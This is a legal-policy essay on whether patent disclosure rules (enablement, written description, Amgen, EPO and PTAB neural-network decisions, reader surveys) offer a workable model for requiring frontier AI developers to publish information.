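# Patent disclosure, trade secrecy and rules for publishing information about frontier AI models

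## Patents, trade secrets and the case for using patents as a model for AI disclosure

Patents and trade secrets are the two main legal protections for technical know-how. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention, and in return can stop others from using it for about twenty years. A firm that relies on trade secrecy publishes nothing, and is protected only while the information stays hidden.

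Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, keep much of what they know about them secret. Many legislators and researchers want more of this information made public, mainly because they think the models could do serious harm, and laws from 2025 and 2026 already require developers to publish some safety information. Inventors have published technical descriptions under patent law for more than two centuries, so patents are an obvious precedent to consider for AI disclosure. Whether they are a good one depends on what the public gets from a patent, who provides it, and what the public gives up in return.

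### Patents

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which may be a product or a process, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. "Exclusive" means that the holder can stop others from making or selling the invention, including anyone who invents it independently. *Patent Disclosure* (Fromer, 2009) explains that the holder need not make or sell the invention, or let anyone else do so, while the patent lasts.

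A patent's specification describes the invention and how to make and use it. The claims, which are the numbered sentences at the end, define what others may not do. Under the U.S. Code's *Application for Patent* chapter (2018 edition), the description must be full and exact enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use the invention. Lawyers call this requirement enablement. The "skilled person" is an imagined reader with ordinary skill in the field. The same document has to serve two audiences that Fromer distinguishes, a technical audience that wants to understand the invention and a legal audience that wants to know how far the right reaches.

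The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) keeps a new application confidential and then publishes it, normally 18 months after filing, whether or not it has decided to grant the patent. But an inventor who withdraws the application early enough can keep its contents private, and one who certifies that they won't apply in another country with an 18-month rule can delay publication until the patent is granted. The office also withholds any application whose publication would be detrimental to national security, so patent law already allows for keeping dangerous information secret.

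Patent law also has a rule on redaction, the removal of protected information from a document before publication. An applicant whose foreign filings disclose less than the American one may ask the USPTO to publish only the shorter version. But if that version would not enable a skilled person to make the invention, the applicant loses certain rights against people who use the invention before the patent issues.

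A patent lasts until 20 years after its filing date if the owner pays the required fees, according to the USPTO's *Patent Term* (2024). After that, anyone may use the invention, with the specification as a guide.

### Trade secrets and open publication

Trade secret law covers a much wider range of information than patent law. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section on trade secrets (2021 edition), includes almost any financial, technical or business information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out. WIPO's *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* lists three similar tests (secrecy, commercial value from secrecy, and reasonable steps to maintain it) and reports that the great majority of countries apply them.

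No office examines or registers trade secrets, and they have no fixed term. A trade secret can be a combination of elements that are each public. It can also be information about something that failed. WIPO gives the example of an unsuccessful attempt to control a drug's side effects, which is valuable because a rival who knew about it could avoid repeating it. By that reasoning, an AI developer's records of failed training runs or safeguards could also qualify.

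Trade secret law protects only against people who acquire, disclose or use a secret improperly. The leading American case, *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), shows both the protection and its limits. Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, began research in 1949 on growing synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. It kept some of the processes secret. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron. Bicron was formed in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970, taking about eight months compared with Harshaw's seventeen years or so.

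The trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that the company claimed, and the Supreme Court held that federal patent law did not prevent this protection. But Harshaw would have had no claim if Bicron had invented the process independently or bought a crystal and reverse engineered it, because both are lawful. A rival who discovers the secret independently may even patent it, according to WIPO's *Trade Secrets* page.

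An inventor's third choice is to publish, and firms sometimes do this deliberately. Foley & Lardner's *Defensive Publication* describes a "defensive publication" as one that puts a fairly comprehensive description into the public domain, where it counts as prior art, the existing knowledge against which patent offices judge whether an invention is new. Others can then no longer patent what the publication describes or an obvious variation on it, and neither can the publisher after a short grace period. Dennemeyer's *Defensive publication or patent application which works best* gives the grace period as one year in the United States and Japan, and six months, under narrower conditions, at the European Patent Office.

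If a government orders an AI developer to publish a technique and offers nothing in exchange, the developer loses the secret and has limited time left to apply for a patent, just as if it had published voluntarily. In legal effect, such an order is much more like open publication than a patent.

### The patent bargain

One old justification for patents is that the public learns an inventor's secret in return for granting a monopoly. The economist Edith Penrose set out the reasoning in 1951, in a passage reproduced in ICTSD-UNCTAD's *Resource Book on TRIPs and Development* (2013), a handbook on international rules for intellectual property. Without some inducement to disclose it, the inventor keeps the secret and it "will die with the inventor". On this view, the best inducement is an exclusive right that protects the inventor against imitators.

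Fromer describes how the Republic of Venice, in the late fifteenth century, required a successful demonstration before officials would grant a patent. The accepted origin of the modern exchange of disclosure for exclusive rights is *Liardet v. Johnson*, an English case of 1778. Lord Mansfield held that an inventor must describe the invention well enough to teach an artisan to make it as well as the inventor could, because otherwise the public would get no benefit when the patent expired. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kewanee*, where it called disclosure the quid pro quo of the right to exclude and described the 17 years of exclusive use that the government then granted in return as a "high price". *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law* (Masur and Ouellette, 2025) likewise describes disclosure as something inventors provide in exchange for patent rights.

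Fromer distinguishes two benefits the public is supposed to get. Once the patent expires, anyone can make the invention. Before then, others can read the specification and design around the invention, improve on it, or use its ideas elsewhere. To show why disclosure matters, she imagines the Wright brothers testing their aeroplane unobserved and obtaining a patent without revealing how it worked. They could then have run the only airline, with the mechanism hidden inside the casing, and nobody outside the company could have developed flight further.

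The bargain theory has a serious problem. Devlin (2010), in *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law*, argues that inventors tend to seek patents for things they could not have kept secret anyway. If a rival can buy the product and take it apart to see how it works, the invention is what Devlin calls self-revealing, and selling it discloses it even without a patent specification. The public has then granted exclusive rights in exchange for information it would have got anyway. Devlin concedes that a good specification is still quicker and cheaper than reverse engineering, and that everyone can read it. But on this view the real purpose of patents is to make it worthwhile to invent and commercialise things that are easy to copy, and disclosure is a side benefit that should give way when it conflicts with that purpose.

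This objection matters more for AI than for most technologies. Customers who reach a model only over the internet cannot take it apart as they could a pump, so they learn little about how it was built from using it. Devlin thinks disclosure is especially important to society for inventions whose workings cannot be learned through use, but then has to ask why anyone would patent one. If inventors keep such inventions secret and patent the others, the patent system obtains the least disclosure where disclosure would be most valuable.

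In *Kewanee* the Supreme Court was less worried about this. Following an earlier judge, it sorted trade secrets by whether the owner believes the invention is patentable, knows it is not, or is unsure. It reasoned that abolishing legal protection for unpatentable secrets would bring very little new disclosure, because firms would instead divide the knowledge among employees, tighten security, and pay the few people who knew everything enough to keep them loyal. The Court did not expect inventors who believed they could get a patent to choose secrecy. Chief Justice Burger called the possibility "remote indeed", in a line that heads IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024). Frontier developers' preference for secrecy gives some reason to doubt that this prediction holds for them.

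Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a patent scholar, supports requiring disclosure but does not treat it as the main reason to have patents. In *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, Ouellette (2012) reverses the usual account, in which patents are granted to obtain disclosure, and argues that "we require disclosure because we grant patents". Writing for IPWatchdog (2013), she explained that the reason to have patents is to encourage people to create and commercialise inventions, and that technical disclosure does not by itself justify the system's costs. But given that the system exists, it makes sense to ask how much disclosure to demand from the people who benefit from it, and whether better disclosure would be worth the weaker incentives and extra administration.

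The two views lead to different designs for an AI rule. If states grant patents in order to obtain disclosure, a government that wants disclosure from AI developers should expect to offer something in return. If Ouellette is right, disclosure is a condition on a privilege that the state grants for other reasons. A similar AI rule would make publication a condition of something developers already want from the state, such as a government contract. On either view, patent law provides no precedent for demanding information from a firm that has asked the state for nothing.

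The patent bargain can also be defended without assuming that anyone reads patents. In *Peripheral Disclosure*, Rantanen points to information that inventors release outside the patent document and would not have released without a patent. If this effect is large, measuring only what patent specifications teach will understate what the public learns. A rule that copied the disclosure duty without the exclusive right would also lose part of the benefit, because the right makes it safe for inventors to share this additional information.

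### What there is to disclose in a frontier model

It is harder to say what "the invention" is for a frontier model than for a crystal or an aeroplane. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers choose the form of the function, then run a training process that adjusts the numbers step by step until the outputs score well on the training data or on other tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce, and reserves "frontier" for the most capable of them. A developer could publish any of the following parts.

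| Part | What publication would contain |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The layout of the network: the kinds of layers, their number and size, and how they connect |
| Data | The material the model learns from, where it came from, and how the developer filtered it |
| Training recipe | The architecture and data mixture together with the settings and the sequence of training steps |
| Compute | The amount of calculation that training took, and the hardware that did it |
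| Weights | The numbers fixed by training, which together with the architecture make up the working model |
| Learned mechanisms | An account of the computations that training has produced inside the weights |
| Safety tests and results | What the developer tested for, how, and what it found, including failures |

People who call for developers to disclose "model internals" can mean at least three different things in this table, and conflating them causes much confusion.

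One meaning is design facts: the architecture, the data, the rest of the training recipe and the compute. People at the company chose these and generally have them on file, so publishing them mostly means writing them up. A second meaning is the weights. The company has all of these and could quickly release an exact copy, but a person who opened the file would see only a very long list of numbers. The third is the mechanisms the model learned in training. Nobody wrote these, and researchers understand them only in part, so the company cannot fully explain them even if it wants to.

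If a model refuses to help a user make a poison, an outsider could seek three kinds of information about why. The design facts might include that the developer rewarded such refusals late in training. The weights would let the outsider run the model and watch it refuse repeatedly. Only an account of the learned mechanism would show what in the request triggered the refusal and whether rewording the request would get past it. An order to disclose "internals" could therefore mean a design document, a file of weights, or the results of research that nobody has finished. If a law does not specify which of these it requires, developers will find it hard to comply with and will be able to evade it easily.

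Something like the third case has come up in patent law before. *Patenting the Unexplained* (2019) discusses a hypothetical researcher who finds that penicillin cures stomach ulcers and can describe the dose and the results in patients, but does not know why it works. Patent doctrine does not require an explanation. That is sensible if the aim is to let other people repeat the cure, but much less so if they want to know when it will fail.

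The information that firms guard also differs from the information that policy researchers want disclosed. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the patent law blog Written Description, lists algorithms, code, training data, architecture, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) as likely candidates for secrecy. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, name data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release as areas where the public knows too little. Only data is clearly on both lists. The public might therefore learn a good deal from disclosure rules that leave the most valuable secrets protected. But the difference makes patents an awkward model for those rules, because patents describe how to build things.

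### The argument from patents to AI

The argument for using patents as a model is usually that patents get inventors to reveal their technology, so a similar rule could get AI developers to reveal theirs. The full argument needs six premises, some of which usually go unstated. The following is a reconstruction, and a defender might phrase some of the premises differently.

The first premise of the case for using patents as a model for AI disclosure is that a legal duty can make firms disclose enough for a skilled outsider to rebuild the invention. If patents do not achieve this, AI disclosure rules modeled on them would fall short in the same way.

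The second premise is that firms accept the duty to disclose because they get something in return. If so, an AI disclosure rule would need a reward of its own, or some other reason to expect firms to comply in good faith.

The third premise is that the thing to be disclosed can be described. A duty to describe it accomplishes little if words cannot convey it or if the developer does not understand it.

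The fourth premise is that someone tests the disclosure and penalises a poor one. A firm that must publish but would rather not has an incentive to be vague, so without a check, the firm that writes the least informative document benefits most.

The fifth premise is that the state may impose the duty to disclose on firms that would choose secrecy. Patent law requires disclosure only from those who apply for a patent, but an AI rule that applied only to volunteers would miss the firms with the most to hide.

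Premise 6 is that the information that lets an outsider rebuild something is also the information the public needs to judge its safety. If it is false, a disclosure could fully meet the patent standard and still leave the public unable to tell whether a model is dangerous, because patents exist to spread technology while the AI rules exist mainly to control risk.

Conclusion: Rules modelled on patent disclosure can make developers publish what the public needs in order to judge frontier models.

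Someone who wants only modest disclosure could weaken Premise 1 and ask for enough detail to check a developer's statements, rather than enough to rebuild the model. Premise 6 is harder to give up because only it connects the purpose of the patent system with that of AI safety rules.

Premises 2 and 5 are also in tension. If inventors disclose because the state rewards them, then the long record of patents comes from people who chose to disclose, and is weak evidence of how firms behave when the state compels them to publish without a reward. A defender can respond by proposing a reward for developers, which would make the rule much more like a patent, but the public would then have to decide how much to offer. Or the defender can rely on compulsion and look for evidence in places where governments have used it.

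## What a patent must disclose, and how the test is applied to neural networks

According to Premise 1, a legal duty can make firms disclose enough for a skilled outsider to rebuild an invention. Patent law formally imposes such a duty, and patent offices have refused or revoked patents on neural networks because the applicant wrote too little about how to train them. But the duty covers only what an applicant claims, and applicants decide what to claim.

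### Enablement, written description and best mode

Besides enablement, the US Patent Act imposes two disclosure duties on applicants. Written description requires the specification to show that the applicant had invented what the claims cover. Best mode requires the inventor to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention.

One good specification usually satisfies all three requirements, but a specification can meet one and fail another. Suppose a chemist invents a glue made from potato starch and knows from experience that it sticks best when cooked at 80 degrees. A specification that gives only a working recipe for 60 degrees enables the glue but conceals the best mode. The chemist might later try to claim a rice-starch version that the original application never mentioned. A skilled reader may well be able to make that version, which would satisfy enablement, but the claim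 would still fail for lack of written description because nothing in the application shows that the chemist had invented it.

The best mode requirement has had little force since 2011, when Congress passed the America Invents Act. The act kept the duty in the statute, but failing to meet it is no longer a reason to cancel a patent or hold it invalid. Before then, a company sued for infringement could search the inventor's records for a better method that the inventor had held back, and could defeat the patent if it found one. An examiner can still reject an application on this ground, but normally sees only the application and cannot tell what the inventor left out. Of the three duties, best mode came closest to making firms disclose know-how they would rather keep secret. A law requiring AI developers to publish their best safety methods could also end up with no penalty that gives anyone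 a reason to enforce it.

European law has one main disclosure rule, sufficiency. Under Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, an applicant must disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. *T 0048/24* (2025), a decision of the Boards of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO), restates the settled test that a skilled person, using the patent and the common knowledge of the field at the filing date, must be able to carry out the invention across the whole breadth of the claim without undue burden. The European rules require the applicant to describe at least one way of carrying out the invention, which need not be the best.

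### How much experimentation is too much

Both systems let a specification leave some work to the reader. American courts use eight considerations to decide how much is too much. These are called the Wands factors, after a 1988 appeal court case, and the US law firm Sterne Kessler lists them in a March 2026 article. Four concern the field: the nature of the invention, the state of the art, the level of ordinary skill, and how predictable results are. Three concern the patent: the breadth of the claims, the amount of direction the inventor gives, and whether there are working examples. The last is how much experimentation a skilled person would still have to do.

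Some of these factors help an applicant who has left details out of a neural network patent, because the field has many skilled people and a very large published literature. But the unpredictability of training counts against the applicant. Sterne Kessler points out that running the same code on the same data twice can produce models that perform differently, and that two identical architectures can behave differently if their training data differ. An applicant who claims a broad class of models without a working example therefore needs to give much more detailed instructions.

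The Wands case was about antibodies. The court accepted that a skilled person could find more of the antibodies in question by routine screening, without undue experimentation. Thirty-five years later, another antibody case showed the limits of that reasoning.

### Amgen v. Sanofi

*Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2023, concerned patents on drugs that lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol. Receptors in the body remove LDL cholesterol from the blood, and a protein called PCSK9 binds to these receptors and degrades them. Amgen and Sanofi each developed an antibody that attaches to PCSK9 and stops it from doing so. In 2011 each company obtained a patent on its own antibody, identified by its amino acid sequence. The dispute was over two more patents that Amgen obtained in 2014, which claimed every antibody that binds to particular places on PCSK9 and blocks it from reaching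 the receptors.

Amgen gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies and offered two methods for finding others. The first, its "roadmap", was to generate a range of antibodies, test which bind to the right part of PCSK9, and then test which of those block it. The second, "conservative substitution", was to take an antibody that works, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test whether the result still works. When Amgen sued Sanofi for infringement, Sanofi replied that the claims covered potentially millions of antibodies that Amgen had never disclosed.

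The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Sanofi. Sanofi agreed that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies, but an applicant who claims a whole class must enable the whole class. The Court called Amgen's two methods little more than "research assignments". Part of the problem was that, as the Court explained, changing a single amino acid can alter what an antibody does in ways scientists cannot always predict. Someone following Amgen's instructions would therefore have to make and test each candidate to find out whether it worked.

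The Court borrowed a comparison from a group of law professors, in which an inventor finds 26 combinations that open a lock with 100 tumblers. The inventor claims every combination that opens it and tells readers to find the others by trying combinations at random. Readers who do this will eventually find more that work, but the inventor hasn't taught them how.

The opinion rests mostly on much older cases. Samuel Morse described his own telegraph but claimed any use of electric current to print characters at a distance, "however developed". William Sawyer and Albon Man made a lamp with a filament of carbonised paper and claimed all fibrous and textile materials. Most of those materials do not work, and Thomas Edison had to experiment for a long time to find a bamboo that did. The Perkins Glue Company invented one starch glue and claimed every starch glue that performed as well as animal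 glue. In all three cases the Court rejected the broad claim but did not object to the inventors protecting what they had made. It summed up the principle in *Amgen* as "the more one claims, the more one must enable".

Under the ruling, applicants may still expect readers to make reasonable adjustments, as in an 1846 case about mixing coal dust into brick clay, where the right proportions varied a little with the clay. They may also be able to claim a whole class based on a few examples, if they identify a quality common to the class that makes its members work. Sawyer and Man's broad claim might have survived if they had found such a quality in fibrous materials.

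A claim to any neural network that achieves a stated result closely resembles Amgen's claim because it defines a class by what its members do. The instruction to "train models until one passes the test" is also close to Amgen's roadmap. But a developer could reply, as Amgen could not, that each training step adjusts the network's numbers in a direction that should improve its score, so training is not a random search. A good training procedure might therefore reliably produce working models across many architectures and datasets, and a developer who could show this would have a reasonable argument for having enabled the class. The developer would still have to describe the procedure, and patent offices have been inconsistent about how much detail they require.

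### Neural networks at the European Patent Office

In *T 0161/18* (2020), a decision of the EPO Boards of Appeal, the applicant wanted to patent a way of using the blood-pressure curve at an outlying artery to calculate how much blood the heart pumps. A neural network converted this curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The applicant's only guidance on training was that the data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The board held that a skilled person could not repeat the training, because the applicant had neither disclosed which data were suitable nor provided even one suitable dataset.

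The lack of detail about training also weakened the applicant's case on obviousness. The applicant argued that the network gave precise results because it accounted for how pressure waves change between the aorta and the peripheral arteries. The board was not convinced, because neither the claim nor the description explained how the network would learn to do this.

This is a weaker precedent than it looks. According to Maucher Jenkins, a firm of patent attorneys, the examiners had refused the application as obvious, and the board itself raised the objection about disclosure. The applicant never answered that objection, and the application would have failed for obviousness anyway. The corresponding American application was not refused, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary.

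The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1669/21* (2024) is far more thorough. The patent covered a method for predicting wear in the heat-resistant lining of vessels that hold molten metal. Its owner claimed a "calculation model" that took broad categories of input, such as material properties and metallurgical parameters, and output the thickness of the lining after use. The patent contained no worked example and did not specify the layout of any neural network, the training method, which measurements to use or the source of the training data.

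The owner argued that none of this mattered because machine learning had become common knowledge, and a network learns during training to give little weight to irrelevant inputs. A steelworks could therefore train one on the data it already recorded. The board replied that training may discount an irrelevant input but cannot make up for an important one that is missing. It added that a steelworks tries to keep its process constant, so its records vary little and a network could easily learn chance correlations from them. In the board's view, the patent offered only the general idea of connecting inputs to outputs through a "black box" and an assumption that success would follow by itself.

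*T 0048/24*, from November 2025, shows how much detail an applicant may be able to give but leave out of its patent. Ebara, a Japanese company, had a patent on a device that takes images of a waste pit, such as one at an incineration plant, and produces "a value representing composition" of the waste. During the appeal, Ebara filed a detailed account of a working system, with sample images, statistics on the training data, the learning algorithm and the accuracy achieved. The EPO Boards of Appeal accepted that this showed one way of making the invention work. But Ebara had not put the information in the patent, and a skilled person would not have known all of it.

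One example would not have been enough in any case. Ebara's system sorted waste into three grades by how much heat it gives off when burned. The claim also covered much finer measures, including a flammability index in steps of one per cent. The board could not see how to get from the coarse system to the fine one, and it revoked the patent.

The board also declined to create special rules for machine learning. It noted that *T 0161/18* does not explain in detail what information was missing, and it treated the gaps listed in *T 1669/21* as specific to that patent. How much an applicant must disclose depends on the case. For instance, a skilled person may be able to work out what sort of model to use if the inputs and outputs are clear.

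The board explained that the burden was undue because readers had no guidance about which candidate models to try, not merely because training and evaluating each one takes considerable effort. In *Amgen*, the Supreme Court similarly agreed that the test is not the total time and effort needed to make everything in the claim. A complete training recipe for a frontier model might therefore satisfy both offices even if only a handful of companies could afford to follow it. Premise 1 would then hold in the legal sense, even though almost nobody outside the industry could rebuild the model.

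EPO examiners had granted both the wear and waste patents, and the boards considered them only because other companies opposed them. Reddie & Grose's *More guidance from EPO on sufficiency requirements for AI patent applications* doubts that examiners would grant the wear patent under the current Guidelines. Even so, the cases matter for Premise 4, which requires someone to test disclosures and penalise poor ones. In both cases, as in *Amgen*, the challenger was a company with its own reasons for wanting the patent invalidated. An AI disclosure law would need an enforcer with comparable motivation, but a rival developer gains much less from exposing a vague safety report than from invalidating a patent that blocks it.

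The EPO's Guidelines are instructions to its examiners, which Reddie & Grose's *EPO examiners now raising insufficiency objections to AI inventions* distinguishes from rules of law. Todd and Hall (2024), in *Updated EPO Guidelines on AI*, quote the wording the EPO added in March 2024. Under this wording, an AI application may be insufficient if it describes the mathematical methods and training datasets in too little detail to reproduce the technical effect over the whole range of the claim. Such an application is "more like an invitation to a research programme".

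Mathys & Squire's *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination* (2026) gives 1 April 2026 as the starting date for the current edition. According to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, a skilled person who follows the application must now be able to get the stated results repeatably, and the application must make it "credible" that the invention achieves the effect in the claim. *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?*, a report on a 2026 conference session led by an EPO examiner and a patent attorney, reduces the office's expectations to a checklist:

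- which model the applicant used, and why
- what the inputs and outputs are
- how the applicant trained the model, and where the data came from
- evidence that the model works across the claimed range

That standard is more uniform than the board in *T 0048/24* was willing to endorse, but an applicant who wants to avoid objections will probably follow it.

Disclosing training data in this sense need not mean publishing it. The Mondaq article suggests that the owner of a private dataset may only have to describe it well enough for a skilled person to assemble another, for example by giving the categories of information and the sample size. It adds that nobody has yet clarified whether this is enough when the original took decades to compile, and it mentions a proposal that applicants deposit their datasets instead. If a description is enough, even the EPO's fairly strict rule lets a developer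 keep its most valuable data secret.

### Neural networks at the US Patent Trial and Appeal Board

In the United States, an applicant can appeal an examiner's rejection to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the USPTO. Sterne Kessler compares two of the Board's 2021 decisions on written description, which differ in whether the machine learning was the new part of the invention.

The applicants in *Ex parte Allen* claimed a method of processing medical records that compiled a list of a patient's medications and used a scoring rubric to decide which to remove. They did not disclose how the system generated the scores or how it should weight and compare them. They wrote that a subject matter expert might specify the weights, or the system might learn them "through a machine learning process, or the like". The board upheld the rejection. The scoring was the inventive step, and the applicants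 had described a result they wanted without explaining how to get it.

In *Ex parte Kirti* the claims included a machine learning model that determines whether a user belongs to a group. The examiner rejected the claims on the ground that the applicants had not supplied the algorithm. The board reversed because the specification gave the training inputs, the desired outputs and the use of the model, and methods for training known kinds of model were well known. A skilled person could choose a neural network, a linear regression or any other suitable model.

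Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements* describes a more recent decision that also favoured the applicant, *Ex parte Husain* (January 2026). SparkCognition had claimed a system that uses machine learning to produce sonar images for underwater devices. The specification identified no particular architecture and gave no working example, but more than 35 paragraphs explained how to generate and train various types of model. The board reversed the rejections for both written description and enablement. It thought less detail was necessary because the claim did not specify any level of performance, such as a given reduction in sonar interference.

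Using familiar technology does not always excuse an applicant from explaining it. *Ex parte Lev* (2024) concerned a method for detecting anomalies with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Such networks were already well studied, with over 10,000 results on Google Scholar. The applicants argued that they only had to explain their new way of manipulating the data, and could treat the network as a black box. The board upheld the rejection for lack of enablement. The applicants' own specification called the task "extremely complex", and the examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the architecture, the parameters and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces).

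*Lev* and *Husain* are hard to reconcile. SparkCognition's long account of training and its undemanding claim explain some of the difference, but another panel could plausibly have decided either case the other way. CMS's *Brevity versus giving away the crown jewels* observes that machine learning applicants find it particularly hard to know how much detail to give, because there is little case law. An AI developer facing a disclosure law that simply demanded "sufficient detail" would have the same difficulty, and more reason than a patent applicant to withhold information when in doubt.

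An applicant who omits the details of a technique because skilled people already know it will struggle to claim that technique as an invention. In *Husain* the board warned that its decision relied largely on the applicant's assertion that skilled people already knew certain aspects of the invention, and it encouraged the examiner to remember this when judging whether the invention was new and non-obvious. This trade-off is sensible because it concentrates disclosure on whatever is new, but it applies only to the new things that an inventor decides to claim.

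### An example: a model that refuses harmful requests

A patent claim to "a language model trained to refuse harmful requests" would fail for lack of novelty, because such models already exist, but it is still a useful example for working out what a developer would have to disclose.

An American examiner could object on two grounds, written description and enablement. For written description, the developer would have to show how it gets a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because after *Allen* it is not enough to write that the model learns this somehow. For enablement, *Amgen* would require a method that works for every sort of language model and every sort of harmful request. A method for one model would be enough only if a skilled person could reliably extend it to the others. An examiner who followed *Lev* might list the architecture, the loss function, the training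 examples and the main settings among the missing items.

The developer would cite *Kirti* and *Husain* in reply. It would argue that training a language model on examples of good refusals is a well-known technique and that the claim promises no particular refusal rate, so describing the examples, the desired answers and the training method should suffice. This argument might succeed, but the developer would have conceded that most of its invention was already known. If it then claimed a more impressive result, such as a model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests while answering nearly all harmless ones, it would need to teach readers how to reach those figures.

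The EPO would probably focus on how broad the claim is and on the training data. An examiner would want to know what counts as harmful, which model the developer used, how it trained the model, what the training examples were like and where they came from. The developer would also need some evidence that the refusals work. A method that stops a model from answering a blunt request for a poison recipe may fail when the user disguises the request as fiction. Ebara's disclosure had a similar gap, because its three grades of waste did not show how to get a precise index. The developer would have to cover disguised requests too, or narrow the claim.

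An examiner with technical training checks the disclosure by reading documents, and would not normally train a model to see whether the described method works. Neither office would routinely ask for the weights, or for an explanation of why the training works, which patent law does not require.

Most applicants who met these objections would narrow the claim, and each step would reduce what they had to disclose.

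| What the developer claims | What the specification has to teach | What the developer can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any language model trained to refuse harmful requests | How to produce such refusals across all the models and requests that the claim covers | Parts of the training recipe that have nothing to do with refusals |
| A language model trained to refuse by one particular method | That method, and enough about the training examples for a skilled person to use it | Other refusal methods, the data behind the model's general abilities, and the weights |
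| A method of writing practice requests for use in refusal training | How to write the requests and use them | Almost everything about the developer's own model, including how often it still complies |

The developer can't narrow its disclosure by calling part of a claim uninteresting. The applicants in *Lev* tried that and lost, because the network was part of the method they had claimed. But a developer who claims only a method of writing practice requests can demonstrate it on a small model that anyone can download, and never mention the model it sells. Before 2011, a competitor might have challenged the patent on the ground that the developer was hiding a better version of the method. Competitors can no longer do this, and such a challenge would not have covered the rest of the model.

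Broad claims are worth more than narrow ones, so developers have some incentive to disclose more if they rely on patents, but hardly any if they rely mainly on secrecy. A secretive developer can fully comply with patent law by patenting a few techniques that rivals would discover or copy anyway and disclosing those properly.

This limit makes sense for patents, because the public gives up only its freedom to use what the inventor has claimed. An AI disclosure law has no claims to set the limit. Legislators who borrowed the enablement standard alone would have a test of how well a developer must describe something, but would still have to decide what the developer must describe.

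## How much patents teach their readers in practice

A patent can satisfy the law and still be of little use to someone trying to build the invention. To find out how often this happens, researchers have surveyed patent readers and graded the experiments that patents describe. Others have measured what inventors did when patents became public sooner or became easier to find. The results suggest that patents speed the spread of ideas but, contrary to Premise 1, often fail as instructions.

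### Surveys of people who read patents

Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers and summarised the results in her 2013 article for IPWatchdog. She found that 64 per cent of them had read patents, even though much of the work in nanotechnology was still basic research with a large scientific literature. Among those looking for scientific rather than legal information, 60 per cent had found something useful. Some mentioned recipes for preparing samples that they could not find in other published work. One respondent trusted patents more than papers when trying other people's technologies, saying that academics deliberately leave essential steps out of their papers.

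Only 38 per cent of the patent readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible. Ouellette and some former colleagues also examined individual nanotechnology patents. These contained technical information missing from the scientific literature, but many lacked details that the group thought necessary to reproduce the invention.

The 38 per cent figure measures readers' opinions, since Ouellette did not ask anyone to try to build the inventions. Instructions that look complete may fail in the laboratory, and a gap that stops a reader from a neighbouring specialty may be trivial for someone skilled in the patent's own field, which is the legal standard. The enablement requirement also allows some experimentation, so a patent that readers call irreproducible may still be valid.

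Some lawyers suggested instead that patents might teach little because researchers are afraid to read them. An American court can award up to three times the normal damages against a company that infringes a patent it knew about. Only 3 of Ouellette's 211 respondents seemed to avoid patents for this reason. A commenter on her article was sceptical, because anyone who avoids patents on legal advice probably also knows not to admit it.

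A follow-up survey of more fields, Ouellette's *Who reads patents?* (2017), found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry rely on patents for technical information more than researchers in other fields. It also asked respondents whether they could recreate the invention in the patent they had most recently read in their field. Freilich reports in *Irreplicable Patents* that in each field, fewer than 45 per cent said yes. Asking about a specific patent is better than asking about patents in general, but the answers are still guesses.

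*Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* (Chien, 2016) collects several older surveys that compared patents with other sources of information. In a 1987 survey of 650 publicly traded firms, patents ranked sixth out of seven ways of learning about other firms' technology, behind doing one's own research, licensing, reverse engineering, publications and hiring. In a 1990s survey of manufacturers, American firms ranked patents third, after publications and informal exchanges, while Japanese firms ranked them first. Chien suggests that Japanese firms may have ranked patents higher partly because Japan's patent office granted fewer of the applications it received, which left competitors free to use more of what they read.

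The differences between industries are at least as large. In a survey, inventors said reading patents had saved them an average of 36 hours in organic chemistry and one hour in digital communication. Chemical patents are relatively easy to search, and drug patents often come out years before the drug goes on sale. Machine learning has more in common with digital communication, so the average across all fields, about 12 hours, probably overstates the time an AI developer would save.

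### The quality of the experiments

In a 2019 draft, Freilich graded the methods of 500 preclinical experiments (those that come before trials in people), randomly sampled from life-science patents and applications. She used a checklist that the journal *Nature* had developed for its own papers.

She did not repeat any of the experiments. She argues that an experiment without basic safeguards, such as assigning animals to treatments at random, is less likely to give the same result when someone else repeats it. Scientists already know that many published results cannot be reproduced. If the experiments in patents have equally poor methods, their results probably fail to reproduce about as often.

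| Safeguard | Experiments in patents | Experiments in scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| States the sample size | 62% | More than 70% |
| Assigns subjects at random | 12% | About 15% |
| Blinds the experimenters | 4% | About 20% |
| Includes statistical analysis | 63% | More than 90% |

The figures for papers are approximate, because they combine several earlier studies. Freilich also found that only 2 per cent of the experiments in patents included a repeat, but had no comparable figure for papers.

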